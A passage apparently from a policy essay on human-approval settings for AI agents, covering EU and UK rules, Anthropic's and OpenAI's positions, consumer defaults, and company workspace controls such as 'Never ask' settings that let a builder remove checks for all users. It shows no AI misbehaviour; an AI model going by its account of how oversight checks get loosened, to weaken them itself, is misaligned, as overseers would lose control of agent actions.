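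A regulator could set a minimum for everyone. The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including the ability to intervene and override them, though an agent that launches a small shop probably wouldn't count as high-risk. Anthropic argues against rules that make people approve every action, because such rules would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It prefers rules that focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene.

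That argument is persuasive for code, but weaker for payments and filings, where an intervention often comes too late. In some of these cases, regulators already require a person to act. For example, the UK requires identity checks for company directors, and the EU requires strong authentication for payments. Both rules apply to the action itself, whichever agent the owner uses and whatever its settings.

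### Consumer and company settings

Designers of consumer defaults should assume that nobody will change the settings and that one person will answer every prompt. The agent should ask only about the few steps that could do the most harm, and in plain language. OpenAI lists purchases, changes to account security and sharing sensitive information among the actions in ChatGPT apps that may need extra review. It also lets eligible personal users choose a default permission for their apps. A choice such as "allow all" should come with a warning that names what it covers, since a consumer has no administrator to notice a bad setting.

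Companies can use more detailed settings because they have people to manage them. They can send card requests to finance and access requests to an administrator, and name deputies to cover absences. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes separate controls for installing a plugin and for what the apps inside it can access, so a company can let staff install a plugin without giving it access to customer records.

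Company settings carry another risk, because the person who relaxes a rule may not bear the consequences. Whoever builds a ChatGPT workspace agent can set some write actions to "Never ask". The agent may also use a shared account, which lets colleagues run it without signing in themselves. A builder who tires of approving newsletter drafts could then remove the check for everyone who uses the agent. The company should let builders tighten the default on their own, but require an administrator's approval for loosening it.
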